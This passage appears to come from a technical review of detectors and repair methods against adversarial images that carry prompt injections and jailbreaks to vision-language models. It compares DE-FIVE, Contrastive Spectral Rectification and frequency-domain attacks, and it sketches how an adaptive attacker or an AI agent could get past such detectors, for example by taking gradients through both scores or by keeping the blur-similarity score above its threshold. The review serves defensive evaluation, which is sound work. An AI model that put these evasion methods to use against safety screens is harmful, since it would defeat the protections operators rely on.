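For the other score, DE-FIVE makes 50 copies of the image, each with a random 99% of it hidden, and runs them through the encoder. It averages the resulting embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent an image inside the model, and subtracts the embedding of the complete image:

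h = average embedding of the masked copies − embedding of the complete image

The detector calculates h for 32 known malicious images and averages the results into a reference. The score for a new image is the cosine similarity between its own h and that reference. The two scores are then added with a weight α:

S = α · S(spectral) + (1 − α) · S(embedding)

Zhong and colleagues set α to 0.2 for prompt injections and 0.1 for jailbreaks because those values gave the best results in their tests. An operator would not know which attack to expect but could use 0.1 for both, since it works almost as well as 0.2 for prompt injections.

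They tested DE-FIVE on two small open models, LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3-Vision. The prompt-injection test had 25 clean images and 300 malicious ones, which tried to change the answer's language, political slant, formality or sentiment, or to insert spam. The jailbreak test had 200 images of each kind. These are the AUCs on LLaVA, in per cent:

| Detector | Prompt injections | Jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
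| Energy ratio alone | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Entropy alone | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Both spectral features | 86.5 | 87.3 |
| Embeddings, 32 known attacks | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Embeddings, 64 known attacks | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| DE-FIVE (spectral features and embeddings, 32 known attacks) | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| VLMGuard, the best earlier detector | 92.9 | 94.3 |

Two spectral features computed from the image alone reach an AUC of about 87%. But adding them to the embeddings improves detection by only two to three points, and doubling the number of known attacks improves it by nearly as much. Zhong and colleagues report a similar lead over VLMGuard on Phi-3.

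The lead on prompt injections is uncertain. The test pairs each image with 20 questions, but the detector never uses the question, so the result depends on only 25 clean images. With so few, the AUC could easily be off by two or three points, which is as large as the lead. A single false alarm would change the false positive rate by four percentage points. All the clean images are from ImageNet, whereas people also give vision-language models screenshots, charts and scanned documents. Sharp lettering has a lot of high-frequency energy, so the spectral score might cause false alarms on such images.

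Zhong and colleagues call DE-FIVE "training-free" because it does not train a classifier, but it still relies on known attacks for its reference. They do not report how it performs when the reference and the test images come from different kinds of attack.

DE-FIVE's designers report no adaptive test either. An attacker who knew about DE-FIVE could compute gradients for both scores, since the Fourier features are smooth functions of the pixels and the embeddings come from the same encoder the attack already has to influence. The random masks would add noise to those gradients, but averaging over many draws defeated the randomised detectors described earlier. DE-FIVE's results therefore apply to the case its designers describe, in which an unskilled attacker generates a malicious image automatically and doesn't know anyone will check it.

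### Contrastive Spectral Rectification

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, measure how a model's embedding of an image changes as they remove fine detail, whereas most of the spectral detectors discussed so far look for a trace in the image or in the network's feature maps. They filtered 1,000 ImageNet photographs more and more heavily and compared CLIP's embedding of each filtered version with its embedding of the original. The embedding changed gradually for clean photographs but abruptly for attacked ones, even at an attack budget of 1/255. Photographs with random noise behaved almost like clean ones, which is an advantage over the edge-consistency detector.

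The method turns this into a test. It blurs the image x slightly to get x_low and calculates

C(x) = cosine similarity( f(x), f(x_low) )

where f is the CLIP encoder. It flags the image if C(x) is below 0.85. Against PGD at 1/255, the AUC was above 95% on all 15 datasets tested and mostly between 98% and 99%. This is the budget at which the input-image version of SpectralDefense did no better than chance on ImageNet. The test needs one extra pass through the encoder, which raised the time per clean image from 3.4 to 4.2 milliseconds.

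If an image fails the test, the method tries to repair it. It looks for a small change δ, of at most 4/255, that maximises

similarity( f(x + δ), f(x_low) ) − similarity( f(x + δ), f(x) )

This moves the embedding towards that of the blurred image and away from that of the suspicious one. The search takes three steps, and the method keeps the best result. Using the blurred image itself would lose details that the model needs to tell similar classes apart.

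Averaged over 16 datasets, CLIP's accuracy was 63.6% on clean images and about 1% under PGD at 1/255. The method raised accuracy under attack to 58.1% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.7 points. Because it repairs flagged images instead of rejecting them, a wrongly flagged photograph usually still gets the right label. An operator can therefore tolerate a higher false positive rate than with a detector that blocks flagged images.

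Some of the accuracy under attack probably comes from the design of the attacks. The attacker usually starts from the correct label and pushes the embedding away from it. The repair step pushes the embedding back towards the correct label, even for images that the model would have misclassified without an attack. On three of the four groups of datasets, accuracy after PGD at 4/255 and repair was higher than on clean images, which is hard to explain otherwise. Nie and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and their ImageNet results for other attacks at 4/255 also fit it. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes FARE, an adversarially trained version of CLIP.

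| PGD attack | Undefended CLIP | FARE | Repair method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.9 | 48.0 | 62.5 |
| Away from the correct label | 0.0 | 46.2 | 60.3 |
| Towards a chosen wrong label | 0.0 | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| Away from the original embedding, without using labels | 0.1 | 46.6 | 49.7 |

An attacker who doesn't use the correct label cannot reveal it, and against such attackers the method is about as robust as FARE. The method is still the better choice in this comparison because FARE loses 16 points on clean images.

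Nie and colleagues attribute the instability to CLIP's sensitivity to middle and high frequencies, which contain 89% to 95% of the energy in its gradients. These percentages may only reflect how many frequencies they count as middle or high. A circle of radius 40, the method's default filter size, covers 10% of the frequencies in a 224-pixel image and 4.5% in a 336-pixel one. They report that low frequencies contain 10% to 11% of the gradient energy for the three encoders that take smaller images and 5% for the one that takes larger images. If they drew the boundary at that radius, the gradient energy is spread almost evenly across frequencies, as Yin and colleagues found for perturbations on CIFAR-10. The energy of a clean photograph is mostly at low frequencies, so blurring an attacked one removes most of the perturbation but little of the picture.

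If this explanation is right, an attack that survives blurring should defeat the method. One that smoothly altered the colours of the whole image did, leaving accuracy after repair at only 3.7%. That attack has no per-pixel budget, so it is not an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense. Nie and colleagues also confined ordinary attacks to low frequencies and found that they needed a perturbation of about 16/255, which produced visible waves, to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks at 2/255. The perturbation therefore had to be about eight times as large, compared with only 1.6 times in Guo and colleagues' results for an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

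Nie and colleagues argue that attacks on CLIP are bound to drift towards high frequencies, because keeping a perturbation at low frequencies works against the attack. However, they assume in their mathematical argument that the most effective perturbation is mostly high-frequency, so the argument cannot prove that every effective one must be. An attacker also doesn't need to avoid high frequencies altogether, only to keep C(x) above 0.85, and both embeddings in that formula have usable gradients. Carlini and Wagner defeated an earlier blurring defence by attacking the blur and the network together. Nie and colleagues varied the attacker's goal in several ways but did not test an attack aimed at their own defence.

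The method also helped larger models against attacks computed on CLIP encoders. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, it raised captioning accuracy from 21% to 64% for LLaVA and from 18% to 57% for Qwen2.5-VL, which uses its own type of encoder. Zhang and colleagues also computed their perturbations on CLIP encoders, so a platform could try using a public CLIP model to screen images before they reach a closed commercial model. Nobody appears to have tested this against their images, and perturbations that survive a screenshot may also survive a slight blur.

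### Frequency-domain attacks on vision-language models

Attackers can also work directly in the frequency domain. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) did this without access to the models' gradients in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*. Their program adds noise to a chosen band of frequencies, sends several versions of the image to the model, keeps the one that best serves the attack and repeats, using at most 100 queries per attack. They tested five open models from the Qwen and BLIP families on ten sets of real and AI-generated images.

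For one task, the models rated how real an image looked on a ten-point scale, and the attack altered only the highest frequencies. On the main model, Qwen2-VL-7B, the average rating of real photographs fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points, depending on the dataset, and that of generated images rose by 0.1 to 0.7. Most of these changes were too small to alter whether the model classified an image as real. The share of photographs from the COCO dataset that it classified as real fell only from 91.6% to 91.0%. The attack was far more effective on BLIP2-6.7B, the larger of the two BLIP models, where the share for photographs from Flickr fell from 78% to 23%.

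For the other task, the attack altered a narrow band of middle frequencies to change the model's captions. The goal was to reduce the similarity between the embeddings of the old and new captions to 0.5. On the main model, the average similarity stayed between 0.74 and 0.95, so a typical caption changed much less than intended.

These attacks show that an attacker can influence a model with a modest number of queries, but they provide little evidence about whether the attacker can also evade detection. Vice and colleagues did not test their images on a detector of adversarial perturbations. Adding noise to a narrow band should make that band stand out in the spectrum, and they observe that the changes leave visible fingerprints in the spectra of generated images. A spectral detector might therefore catch these perturbations more easily than those from ordinary PGD. The spectrum-shaped attacks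 on classifiers described earlier are a greater threat to these detectors because they follow the image's own spectrum.

### AI agents as attackers

Defenders may not be able to rely on few people having the skill to design adaptive attacks, because an AI agent can read a defence's paper and code, write an attack for it, examine the result and try again. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since each defence needs its own. This is a fair judgement of fixed programs such as AutoAttack, but not of agents that can write a new attack for each defence.

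Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) measured this in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published defences on their own. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises, which have clean and simple code, but only 13% of those from real research projects. An agent using a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

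Even the lower figures show that an agent can automate some adaptive attacks. They come from early 2025, and models have become much better at programming since then, so 21% is probably a minimum for what agents can do now. The benchmark covers many kinds of defence, and its rates do not measure how often an agent would succeed against a spectral or depth-based detector. Such detectors may be among the easier targets, because their scores are short formulas and researchers have already published attacks on a model and a detector together. The attacks by Bryniarski and colleagues showed that computation is not much of an obstacle either.

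If agents can supply the expertise, a detector with public code loses most of the protection it gets from attacks being hard to design. A hidden detector keeps more of its protection, because an agent still needs a copy of it, a good substitute or many queries to test an attack. Developers can use the same agents to look for weaknesses before deploying a detector, though a failed attack would still be little evidence that the detector is robust.
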